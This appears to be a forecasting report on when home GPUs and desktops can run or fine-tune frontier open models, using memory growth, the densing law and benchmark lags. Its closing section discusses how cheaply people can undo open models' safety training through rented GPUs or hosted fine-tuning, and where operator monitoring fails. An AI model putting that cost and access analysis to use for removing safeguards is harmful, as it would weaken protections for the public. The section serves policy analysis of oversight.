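Epoch AI hasn't published an update of this study, but its Capabilities Index allows a rough one. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9. Epoch AI lists it as a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, which would fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. Its score falls between those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), from February 2025, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), from April 2025, about ten months earlier. Epoch AI's range for the Qwen model is 141 to 151, which includes the scores of both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 (August 2025), so any lag from about six to twelve months is plausible.

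The Intelligence Index suggests something similar. Qwen3.6 27B, whose weights take up about 15 GB at 4 bits, scored 46 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 48 in November 2025, so the lag was at least five months. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists the top scores at the end of April as 60 for GPT-5.5 and 54 for the best open models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro. A home user with one gaming card was therefore 14 points behind the frontier, and 8 of those points came from having to use a small model instead of the best open ones.

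By September, according to Mozilla, the best model that ran on one graphics processor was 23 points behind. The gap may not have grown by as much as nine points, because Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between and Mozilla doesn't specify the processor. But these figures show no sign that it is closing.

A lag of six to twelve months still looks about right for 2026, although these checks cover only two models, both from the first half of the year. Small models have kept pace even though frontier models improved a lot in that time.

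### The best model for a 128 GB laptop

A Hugging Face article instead holds the hardware constant, using the most expensive MacBook Pro. That laptop had 128 GB of unified memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, though its memory bandwidth rose by about half, from 400 to 614 GB/s. For each of five dates, the article picks the best open model that fits in memory and generates at least five tokens per second.

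| Date | Model | Intelligence Index (version 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The March 2025 entry does not follow the article's rule, because Qwen 2.5 72B was still available and scored higher. With that entry corrected, the series is flat for a year and then jumps twice.

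Mixtures of experts explain the first jump. A laptop of the time could generate only 8–12 tokens per second with a dense 70-billion-parameter model because it had to read about 40 GB for each token. It could run gpt-oss-120b at 40–60 tokens per second because that model, though larger, uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token. In April 2026, heavier compression let DeepSeek V4 Flash fit in a laptop's memory, and better training for reasoning brought Qwen3.6 27B to within a point of its score. The better training matters more for ordinary users because Qwen3.6 27B needs less than a fifth of the memory. Someone with a gaming card can now run a model nearly as good as the one that fits on the most expensive laptop.

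Hugging Face summarises the rise from 10 to 47 as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The arithmetic is right, but an index point is not a fixed quantity of intelligence. The index is an average of test scores with a maximum of 100, so a score of 47 can double only once more. The article's extrapolation to a score of 75 by May 2027 will also be hard to check, because the index has moved to version 5.0.1, which uses a different set of nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The series does show that almost none of the two years of progress came from extra memory.

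### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to turn this kind of progress into a rate. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size ÷ actual size

where the effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference series would need to get the same scores. To find it, they trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They fitted a formula that predicts a reference model's error on the test answers from its size and the amount of training text. A second curve, based on larger finished models, converts that error into a test score. Running both steps in reverse turns any model's score into an effective size. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

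The researchers measured the density of 29 open models using five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By September 2024 the best models had reached about 3. Density doubled roughly every 3.3 months among the densest models of each date, so a developer could match a given score with half the parameters 3.3 months later.

Later models fit this rate fairly well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 117 billion parameters and scored 33 on the index. At 3.3 months per halving, a model of about 20 billion parameters should have matched that score by late April 2026. Qwen3.6 27B, released that month, is slightly larger but scored 46.

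Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the choice of tests, and that some developers had included test-like material in their training data. They also found that small models made by cutting down large ones usually had lower density than the originals, probably because they hadn't been trained for long enough. Most of the progress came from training on more and better text. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, up from 1.4 trillion for Llama 1.

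The paper combines the law with the growth of computing power per dollar to predict how quickly the best model that a chip of a given price can run will improve. For home users the relevant figure is memory, which grows more slowly, but using it instead hardly changes the prediction. Density doubles several times a year, so even a doubling of memory every four years adds very little.

### Scores that overstate small models

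The most common objection to these measurements is Epoch AI's warning that developers tune small models for particular tests. Results on private benchmarks support it indirectly. If open models in general trail by nearly twice as long on secret questions as on public ones, and small models are tuned at least as heavily, a seven-month lag on public tests could be more than a year in practice.

The LM Arena results give a partial answer. Developers can't train on the exact questions there, because users write their own, and small models were still only about a year behind. Voters judging a single answer may reward a pleasant style, but they aren't rewarding memorised solutions. A forecaster can reasonably use 12 months as the central estimate of the lag for everyday use and six months as the optimistic one.

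### Facts a small model cannot hold

Tuning affects how trustworthy the scores are. Factual knowledge is a more fundamental problem, because a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but has to store facts, such as the year a provincial museum opened, in its weights.

Li wrote 1,400 questions of this kind, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists, and used them to test 93 open models of known size. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did, as expected if facts are spread across all the experts.

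Li then checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, which is too small to distinguish from zero and well below the 1.29 points the densing law implies. But on GPQA-Diamond, models of a given size gained about two points a month. Li's regression covers all models, while the densing law describes only the densest at each date, so the result doesn't strictly refute the law, but this difference in coverage seems unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

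In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result with another kind of fact. They asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. In the 16 ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models whose sizes they compared, parameter count and the amount of published work on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. A small model can therefore be reliable on popular subjects and still invent sources on obscure ones.

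Kimi K3 is 70 times as large as the 40-billion-parameter model that fits on an RTX 5090. At 16 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, the smaller model would answer about 29 percentage points fewer of Li's questions correctly. This estimate extrapolates Li's line beyond the largest model in the data, which had 1.6 trillion parameters. If the pattern holds, waiting for better small models won't close the gap, and when consumer hardware can reach a given level of this one ability will depend on its memory.

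The usual reply is that a small model can look facts up. Li cites earlier research in which models that had failed to answer questions about obscure subjects from memory answered correctly when given a relevant document. Documents stored on a local disk are cheap to keep and leave the user's questions private. Web search covers far more but sends queries to another company, which removes one of the reasons for running a model at home. Looking things up also works best when the model has enough background knowledge to identify what it is missing.

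### Longer answers and longer tasks

Some of the recent progress of small models comes from longer reasoning, which makes users wait longer for answers. Epoch AI found that the average output length of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year, compared with 2.2 times for other models. Xiao and colleagues suggest that future versions of their measure should count computation per answer instead of the number of parameters. By that measure, a small model that reasons for ten times as long would look much less efficient.

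Newer designs with small KV caches need little extra memory for longer answers, and the extra time is tolerable on a fast card. An RTX 5090 that has to read 15 GB per token can generate at most about 120 tokens per second. At half that speed, a 20,000-token answer takes five and a half minutes. If answers grew fivefold again, each would take nearly half an hour.

Small models have more trouble catching up on long tasks. Even large open models fall behind closed ones when they have to track a lot of material. Mozilla reports that on a test that hides several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%. Few comparable results exist for models that fit on a gaming card, but there is little reason to expect these models to do better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about 40 times their size.

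Many people don't need a model that can work alone for a day. Mozilla judges that either a closed or an open model will do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours, although it compared closed models with the best open ones, not with small ones. One programmer who commented on *How far behind are open models* has access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B, and sometimes chooses the smaller model because supervising it closely means the programmer still understands the code afterwards. Forecasters who refer to "a model as capable as today's best" should therefore specify whether they mean answering hard questions, which small models learn to do within about a year, or working alone for a day, for which nobody has yet measured the lag.

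## Combining the trends into a date

A date follows from three numbers: the memory gap today, the growth rate of the hardware's memory, and the growth rate of the model's needs. Call the hardware's memory *H* and the memory the model needs *M*. If they grow by the fractions *g* and *m* each year, then after *t* years the hardware has *H*(1 + *g*)ᵗ and the model needs *M*(1 + *m*)ᵗ. Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

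*t* = ln(*M* ÷ *H*) ÷ [ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *m*)]

The numerator measures the gap, and the denominator measures how fast hardware closes it. Hardware improvements compound, so halving the gap saves the same number of years whether the gap is 50-fold or 4-fold.

The two lines will cross only if the hardware grows faster than the model. If both grow at the same rate, the denominator is zero and the gap never changes. If the model grows faster, *t* is negative, meaning the lines crossed in the past and are now moving apart. For a model that already exists, *m* is zero. For a fixed level of capability, *m* is negative because developers keep reaching the same scores with fewer parameters.

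The formula treats growth as smooth, but new flagship cards arrive about every two years, so the real date would be that of the first launch after the calculated date.

### One gaming card

Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1,562 GB of memory, including 2 GB for overhead and a short text. That is 49 times the 32 GB of an RTX 5090, or 47 times if each parameter takes the typical 0.54 bytes. From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090, flagship memory grew by 7% a year. At that rate, a flagship card would have enough memory in about 57 years, which is the natural log of the 49-fold gap (3.89) divided by the log of annual growth (0.068). At 30% a year, it would take about 15 years. Halving the bits per weight would bring the date forward by ten years at 7% growth and by less than three years at 30%.

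The table uses the slow, middle and fast growth rates for flagship cards, with 30% as an outer limit. All dates count from December 2026.

| Version of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap | 5% a year | 10% | 18% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published, about 4.5 bits per weight | 49 times | 2106 | 2067 | 2050 | 2041 |
| 2.5 bits | 27 times | 2094 | 2061 | 2046 | 2039 |
| 1.7 bits, with a large loss of quality | 19 times | 2086 | 2057 | 2044 | 2038 |

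A growth rate of 30% a year has a precedent, since memory on graphics cards grew about 35% a year between 2000 and 2017, from 64 MB to 11 GB. Nothing since 2017 suggests that gaming cards will return to that pace, although memory on the best data-centre chips still grows 30% a year.

The 2067 date is unreliable because the flagship series covers less than ten years, and extending it over forty assumes that people will still buy graphics cards in roughly their present form. The table supports the weaker claim that a single gaming card will not hold this model before about 2040 unless the trend changes.

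The formula gives no future date for the largest open model of the day. The largest open models have grown about 2.6 times a year, so with hardware growing at 10% the denominator is −0.86 and *t* is −4.5 years, which points to the middle of 2022. That is roughly right, since Llama 2 70B, compressed to 4 bits, already needed 1.6 times the memory of the top gaming card in July 2023. Three years later, Kimi K3 needed 49 times the memory of the top card.

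A pause in model growth would help only briefly. If the largest model stayed at 2.8 trillion parameters for two years while card memory grew by 18% a year, the gap would fall from 49-fold to 35-fold, but it would return to 49-fold five months after models resumed their old pace. Cards could catch up if the slowdown were both drastic and lasting. With card memory growing at 18% a year, catching up would take 33 years if models grew by 5% a year, 55 years at 10% and 151 years at 15%.

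The fixed-capability question gives a much earlier date, which can be calculated in two ways. The direct way is to add the measured lag to the date when a closed model reached the target. Epoch AI found that models that fit on one gaming card trail the best models of any kind by six to twelve months. By Raschka's count, Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on about 1 September 2026, so a gaming card should run a model with equivalent scores between March and September 2027. For today's best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, the same lag gives a date in the middle or at the end of 2027.

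These dates are for public tests. On tests with secret questions, open models trail by eight to ten months instead of four to six, according to *How far behind are open models*. If small models' lag grows in the same proportion, it could approach two years, and they might not match Kimi K3.1 Pro until the summer of 2028.

The indirect method uses the densing law, under which the parameters needed for a given score halve every 3.3 to 3.5 months. An RTX 5090 can hold 40 to 52 billion parameters, depending on cache design. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 54 to 70 times as many, so closing the gap takes about six halvings, or 20 to 21 months. Counted from the model's announcement in October 2026, that also gives the summer of 2028. The direct method gives an earlier date partly because the law describes the most efficient models of each period. Very large models are rarely among them, so a small model needs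 fewer halvings to match one than the parameter counts suggest.

Price data suggest slower progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate technical progress, the paper looked only at open models, where hosting companies compete and margins should be thin, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left a factor of about three a year. If the memory needed for a given score fell only that fast, a gaming card would first be able to run a model that matches Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2030. The figure suits computation better than memory, because a mixture of experts can cut the cost of each token without needing less memory. But it does include the cost of the extra tokens that reasoning models generate, which the densing law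 ignores.

Spring 2027 to late 2028 is therefore a reasonable range for when a model running on one 32 GB card will match Kimi K3.1 Pro's general test scores, with 2030 as a pessimistic outlier.

Most gamers have less memory than that. A 12 GB card can hold about 15 billion parameters at 4 bits with a modern cache, which puts it about six months behind an RTX 5090 at 3.5 months per halving. Heavier compression can shorten the wait, but it reduces accuracy on some tasks. In *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, Bartlett (2026) tested Bonsai 2 27B, a version of Qwen3.8-27B in which each weight has only three possible values. Its file takes 7.2 GB, and it generates text 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version. On Bartlett's own test of sorting requests, Bonsai got 12 of 47 right, compared with 19 for the 4-bit version, and the whole loss came from one field of the answers. This was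 a small hobbyist test, but it fits the wider pattern that heavy compression damages particular skills and leaves others intact.

### A desktop for $10,000

A high-memory desktop starts much closer to running Kimi K3.1 Pro. People already run models with several hundred billion parameters on such machines. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reports that Axel Labs ran the 748-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at its published precision on one RTX 4090 with a large amount of system memory. The model's weights would take up about 400 GB if they used the same number of bits per weight as DeepSeek's previous large model.

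The rest depends on price. In the quotes that Wang and colleagues collected, a desktop with 512 GiB of memory cost about $41,000, and the last 256 GiB cost about $59 per GiB. If additional memory cost the same per GiB, a desktop that held all of Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost just under $100,000. A buyer with that much money and a suitable workstation motherboard could build one now.

A $10,000 budget buys 128 GiB of system memory and an RTX 5090, for about 169 GB of memory in total. The remaining gap is about ninefold. If memory per dollar grows at the middle rate of 6% a year, closing that gap takes 38 years.

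But that estimate uses prices from a severe shortage. In 2025 Apple sold a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory for $9,499. If prices returned to that level, the gap would shrink to about threefold even without technical progress. The next table adds this recovery as a single step, then applies the growth rate to the remaining gap. In the fast case, prices recover by the start of 2028 and memory per dollar then grows by 23% a year. In the middle case, prices recover by the start of 2029 and memory per dollar then grows by 6% a year. In the slow case, memory per dollar does not grow.

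| Version of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, about 4.5 bits per weight | 2033 | 2048 | never |
| 2.5 bits | 2030 | 2038 | never |
| 1.7 bits, with a large loss of quality | 2028 | 2031 | never |

A machine like the Mac Studio, with 819 GB/s of memory bandwidth, would generate at most 14 tokens per second at 4 bits, and real software might reach half of that. This is too slow for comfortable conversation but far better than the three tokens per second that ordinary desktop memory allows. A forecast that required 20 tokens per second would need a second crossing time, for bandwidth, and the forecast date would be the later of the two.

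Tripling the memory that $10,000 buys would not make the moving frontier reachable. Even if memory per dollar grew at the fast rate, the extra memory would offset only about 18 months of growth in the largest open models.

A larger home machine doesn't make much difference to the fixed-capability date. By the densing law, a model that fits in 169 GB should match Kimi K3.1 Pro after about a year instead of 20 months, but in practice large home machines have had a smaller advantage. In Hugging Face's comparison from May 2026, the best model for a 128 GB laptop scored only one point more than a model that fits on a gaming card.

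### Fine-tuning an adapter

Training an adapter for Kimi K3.1 Pro takes at least 1,586 GB of memory before activations. With 20 GB added for activations and software, the total is 3% more than running the model takes, which delays the crossing by a few months. If training took 30% more memory than running, the delay on a gaming card would be about three years at 10% growth and 18 months at the fast rate. On the $10,000 desktop, the fast date would move from 2033 to 2034 and the middle date from 2048 to 2052.

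Software can matter more than these margins. The dates assume a program that trains adapters on top of Kimi's 4-bit experts. If the program had to expand the weights to 16 bits, as in the LMSYS run, it would need 3.6 times the memory. At 10% annual growth, that would add 13 years, although a few months of programming could remove the delay.

Training every weight takes 1,400 times the card's memory. Even if memory grows 18% a year, a gaming card would not have that much until about 2070.

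For a fixed level of capability, running and fine-tuning a model become possible at almost the same time. An RTX 5090 can already train an adapter for a 32-billion-parameter model. When a model of that size matches Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores, owners of the card will be able to fine-tune it on the day of its release. If the first model to match those scores needs 45 billion parameters, they will have to wait a few months for a smaller one to fine-tune.

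### Which input moves the date most

The table below changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. With all inputs at their middle values, the dates are 2067 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on a gaming card and 2048 for the $10,000 desktop.

| Input | Range | Gaming card | $10,000 desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of memory | 5–18% a year per card; 0–23% per dollar | 2106 to 2050 | never to 2034 |
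| Bits per weight | 4.5 to 1.7 | 2067 to 2057 | 2048 to 2031 |
| Recovery of memory prices | never, or by 2028 | – | 2065 to 2047 |
| One-off jump to a 96 GB card | no or yes | 2067 to 2056 | – |
| Purpose | running, or an adapter with 30% more memory | 2067 to 2070 | 2048 to 2052 |
| Length of text | 8,000 to a million tokens | no change | no change |

For a fixed model, the growth rate of memory affects the forecast date most, because it divides the whole expression while the other inputs enter through a logarithm. Estimating it carefully therefore matters more than getting the cache size exactly right. The starting date also matters little. Counting from the RTX 5090's launch instead of from today makes the card's dates two years earlier.

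A one-off memory saving brings the date forward by more years when memory grows slowly. In the middle case, compressing a model from 4.5 to 1.7 bits per weight brings the date forward by ten years for the card, whose memory grows at 10% a year, and by more than 16 for the desktop, whose memory grows at 6%. Heavy compression is therefore the most promising route for people with large, expensive machines, provided they can accept the loss of quality.

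The order of importance is different for a fixed level of capability. Under the densing law, changing the growth of card memory from 5% to 18% a year moves the date by less than a month. Replacing the law's rate with the slower one from Gundlach and colleagues moves it by about two years, and the choice between public and secret tests can move it by a year. The date also depends on the skill, since Epoch AI found a longer lag for cybersecurity.

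Whether consumer hardware catches up with the newest frontier models depends only on how fast those models grow. While they more than double in size each year, no plausible rate of hardware improvement is enough.

### Osman's forecast for one RTX 5090

Several people have published their own dates. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Osman (2026) predicted that "GLM 5.2 class intelligence" would run on a single RTX 5090 within roughly 18 months, by late 2027, and called this estimate conservative. Osman heads a company that helps people and businesses run models on their own hardware. The forecast is for any model as capable as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 itself has 744 billion parameters, and Osman says it can run on a server with eight workstation cards.

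The talk cites the densing law from a later version of the study, which covers 51 models and finds a halving time of 3.5 months. That rate does give Osman's date, since shrinking 744 billion parameters to 40 billion takes 4.2 halvings, or 15 months, and shrinking them to 27 billion takes 17 months.

By one measure, the forecast came true more than a year early. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 in August 2026, one point behind GLM-5.2. Tunguz gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51, which would put Qwen one point ahead. Either way, the two are level for practical purposes, and GLM-5.2 had come out only two months earlier. At 4 bits, the Qwen model takes up half of an RTX 5090's memory. Compression might lower its score by one to three points, but the card also has room for a 6-bit version, which should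 lose less.

This result also helps test the lag. By yaroslavvb's count, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Adding two months puts the best gaming-card model about five and a half months behind the closed frontier in August 2026, slightly less than the six-month end of Epoch AI's range.

Whether Qwen3.8-27B is in GLM-5.2's class depends on how that class is defined, and Osman named no test. Qwen3.8-27B used 160 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with a median of 43 million for similar models, so at equal speed its user waits almost four times as long. Tunguz gave 25 tasks from a venture capital firm to Qwen3.8-27B on a local machine and to DeepSeek V4 Flash in the cloud. Both averaged 8.0 out of 9, but the local model took 7.2 seconds per answer and the cloud model took 1.1. A DeepSeek model graded the answers, and 25 tasks are too few to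 reveal small differences.

Users can get faster answers by turning off long reasoning, with some loss in score. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B, an earlier model of the same size, used a quarter as many tokens with its reasoning mode off and scored five points lower on the index.

Small models have more difficulty matching large ones on stored knowledge than on reasoning and programming. GLM-5.2 has about 28 times as many parameters as the Qwen model, which corresponds to a gap of about 23 percentage points on the line Li fitted to questions about obscure facts. Osman's forecast was too cautious for reasoning and programming tests, but for stored knowledge it may never come true on a 32 GB card.

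### Forecasts for 2028 and 2029

In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder asks when an open model at the level of Claude Fable 5 will fit on an even smaller machine, an ordinary MacBook Air. Mythos is an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Pateder assumes that laptops do not improve, which makes the forecast cautious, and expects real-world parity 6 to 12 months after benchmark parity.

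The measured lags provide a check on the date of early 2029 for a 16 GB laptop. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached its score on the index Raschka uses, so early 2029 allows more than two and a half years to match it. Reserving 4 GB of the laptop's memory for the operating system and 3 GB for the cache and overhead leaves 9 GB, enough for about 17 billion parameters at 4 bits. The densing law implies that a model this size trails one that fills an RTX 5090 by about six months. Adding those six months and the usual lag of six to twelve months to June 2026 gives benchmark parity between June and December 2027. Pateder's own allowance puts real-world parity between December 2027 and the end of 2028.

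A 17-billion-parameter model will therefore probably match Fable 5 on benchmarks before early 2029, and that date seems about right as a cautious forecast for matching it in everyday usefulness. The smaller model is again unlikely to match Fable 5's knowledge. Li estimates that Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion parameters, and if that is even roughly correct, a 17-billion-parameter model would score about 37 percentage points lower on Li's questions.

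A forecaster who writes on Substack as solresol expects a Mythos-class model to run on a consumer graphics card in 2028, or perhaps 2029. The forecast assumes that open models take 4 to 8 months to catch up with closed ones, and that models small enough for a gaming card then take another 10 to 20 months, for a total of 14 to 28. The second stage is the weak part of the estimate, because small models can improve without waiting for large open ones to catch up first. Epoch AI measured the whole lag between the closed frontier and models that run on a gaming card at 6 to 12 months, and Qwen3.8-27B took only two months to catch up with GLM-5.2.

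The longer estimate could still be right about reliability. solresol distinguishes having last year's frontier features from having last year's "frontier dependability", which comes later, and the results on secret tests suggest the same. solresol also admits to a poor forecasting record, usually from being too cautious.

### A trend line that reached its date

The date forecast by one published extrapolation has already arrived. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) measured how many months open models trailed closed ones on the Intelligence Index. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line fitted to it reached zero on 3 December 2026.

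Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, doubted the line and repeated the exercise on all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis made available. On average, open models lagged by just under five months, and this gap stayed almost flat over the whole period. Much of the apparent catching-up came from programming, where open models went from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other measures, the gap had grown moderately. Four of the 18 measures are combined indices that overlap with the rest, so the measures are not independent, but they are much better evidence than a single line.

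On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days, which is closer to the flat average than to zero. The comparison isn't exact because Raschka used the Progress Index, while Dborin's line came from the Intelligence Index.

Scores on the Intelligence Index made the forecast look better for a while. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October 2026, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Moonshot had not yet published the weights. By early December the model was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Its score was now 46 to 47, which suggests that the index had changed version. Claude Fable 5.2 had also come out since October.

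The gap widens and narrows as the two sides take turns releasing models, so a line fitted to one index can look wrong two months later. A constant lag taken from several tests is a safer assumption for the dates above. Epoch AI's average of four months for the first part of 2026 supports this assumption.

### Events that would break the trends

Some events would bring the fixed-model dates forward sharply. NVIDIA already sells a workstation card with 96 GB, and a gaming card with as much memory would bring the middle date forward by 11 years. High-bandwidth flash could have a much larger effect because four stacks would hold all of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a manufacturer sold a home machine with four stacks at an affordable price, most of the dates for running the model would immediately become obsolete. Better compression could also bring the dates forward. Bonsai's file uses about 2.1 bits per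 weight, and a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro compressed to that level would need 23 cards instead of 49. At 10% growth, that would save eight years if the quality holds up on a model a hundred times as large.

A longer memory shortage would push the dates back, most of all for the desktop. If prices never recovered, its middle date would move from 2048 to 2065.

Decisions by developers and governments affect the other two questions. EconoTimes reports that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year or more. A slower schedule alone would not let home hardware catch up, because even if each step in size took twice as long, the largest open model would still grow about 1.6-fold a year.

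Developers might also stop publishing their best models. EconoTimes reports that a document attributed to DeepSeek sets out three release tiers, with conditions on publishing weights. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes several fictional scenarios, all presented as plausible, for a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. In one, the developer publishes the weights as usual. In another, companies get access first, and consumers get only limited access later. In a third, the model stays within laboratories and ministries.

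An end to open releases would make the moving-frontier question easier, because the frontier would stop moving. If it included small models, it would undermine the fixed-capability forecast, because the best model for a gaming card would stop improving and its lag would grow by a day every day. The dates for Kimi K3.1 Pro would not change, because people already have the weights.

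## Who can modify a model's safeguards when hardware is scarce

Even on the fast assumptions, a $10,000 desktop will not have enough memory to train an adapter for Kimi K3.1 Pro until 2034. But the high cost of hardware for fine-tuning large models does not necessarily mean that few people can change what this model refuses to do before then.

Scarce hardware limits who can modify a model's safeguards only if hardware is the main obstacle. Researchers have found that people can undo the safety training in open models at a small cost compared with training the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to do so, and the concern is the highly motivated few. For very large models, the limit also holds only if people must own the hardware they use, each of them must modify the model separately, and no smaller model would serve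 as well.

### Renting by the hour

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill the memory of about eleven H200 data-centre GPUs. Training an adapter takes slightly more memory, so a run needs at least twelve GPUs. In practice it needs sixteen, because large providers rent them in machines of eight. The table compares buying sixteen H200s with renting them. The purchase price comes from Jarvislabs' *H200 Price Guide* (2025) and excludes the servers that hold the GPUs. The hourly prices for AWS reservations and CoreWeave come from Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026), and the other hourly prices come from Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026). Jarvislabs and Hyperbolic both rent out GPUs.

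| Source of 16 H200s | Listed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | $30,000–40,000 per GPU | $480,000–640,000 |
| Jarvislabs | $4.59 per GPU per hour | $1,760 a day |
| AWS, reserved in advance | $47.76 per machine of eight per hour | $2,290 a day |
| CoreWeave | $50.44 per machine of eight per hour | $2,420 a day |
| Largest cloud companies, on demand | $10.00–10.60 per GPU per hour | $3,840–4,070 a day |

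A day is more than enough for a modest run. If each H200 worked as fast as the H100s in the SlideDP tests did on a mixture of experts, sixteen of them would get through the 10 million tokens of contracts in the earlier law firm example in about half an hour. Even if splitting the model across two machines cut the speed to a fifth, the run would take less than three hours. That would leave the rest of the day for loading the weights, fixing mistakes and trying other settings.

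The firm would therefore spend a few thousand dollars, compared with nearly $100,000 for a desktop that could hold the model. At Jarvislabs' rate, buying the GPUs pays off only after nine to twelve months of continuous use, even without counting servers and electricity.

If the training program had to expand the weights to 16 bits, the run would need six machines instead of two and would cost $5,300–12,200 a day. A small business could still afford that.

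Renting has become harder this year, though, and a new customer who wants sixteen GPUs by the next day may not get them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. Jarvislabs warns that H200 prices have moved by double-digit percentages within a week, and that "available" on a pricing page often means a waiting list.

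The hardware shortage has raised the cost of renting GPUs much less than the price of home hardware. Jarvislabs' rate for an H200 rose 21% in eleven months, from $3.80 to $4.59 an hour, while the cheapest RTX 5090 rose to more than twice its launch price. This makes renting more attractive relative to buying, so a forecast for home machines is little help in estimating how many people can fine-tune a large model a single time.

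### Hosted fine-tuning and its checks

Some companies also run the machines for their customers. The customer supplies examples or a scoring program, and the company trains an adapter on its own GPUs. Fireworks charges for this by the token and quotes $65 for a short run on Kimi K3. The model's original weights take up 1.56 TB, too much for home hardware, but Fireworks can serve many customers' adapters from a single copy. Customers share the cost of hosting that copy, and each additional adapter adds almost nothing to it.

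Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* works similarly, except that the customer's program controls the training from an ordinary computer. The service has no waiting list. The company's *Model Lineup* lists 22 models, from one with a billion parameters to Kimi K2.5, which belongs to Moonshot's trillion-parameter K2 family.

The operator of a hosted service is well placed to notice misuse, because the training examples and the model's answers pass through its machines. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) shows which powers an operator can reserve:

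- Customers must give accurate account details and may not hide their identity or be on a sanctions list.
- The company may review a customer's activity and data, by hand or automatically.
- It may suspend an account at once if it sees a security risk, possible fraud or a breach of its rules on acceptable use.
- Customers normally have 30 days to retrieve their work after an account closes, but the company doesn't promise this to anyone it removes for breaking the rules.

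The terms give the company the right, "but not the obligation", to conduct the review, so the protection depends on how much the company chooses to look. Customers with confidential data want it to look as little as possible. Fireworks doesn't log prompts by default, which helps keep the law firm's data confidential but makes it harder to reconstruct a misuse.

Even a diligent reviewer has to tell harmful work from legitimate work that resembles it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) describes this problem for closed models. Someone who asks a model to find weaknesses in software may be planning a break-in or repairing their own product, and the requests can look the same.

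An operator's oversight also ends when the customer downloads the fine-tuned model. Thinking Machines Lab lets customers download any checkpoint they have saved, which appeals to businesses that don't want to depend on one supplier. A check before the download is therefore more useful than one afterwards. For example, the operator could test whether the model still refuses requests that the original refused.

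A company that only rents out GPUs knows who pays and how long the machines run, but it may not know which model is on them. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish these general cloud services from dedicated model hosts, which know which models their customers use. A developer could therefore arrange some monitoring with a host, but nobody is positioned to monitor a model on a private computer.

### Sharing a modified model

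Only one person has to do the fine-tuning if they then publish the modified model. Many licences allow this. Lambert lists DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 among those with the MIT licence, which permits modification and redistribution. A stricter licence is unlikely to deter someone with bad intentions.

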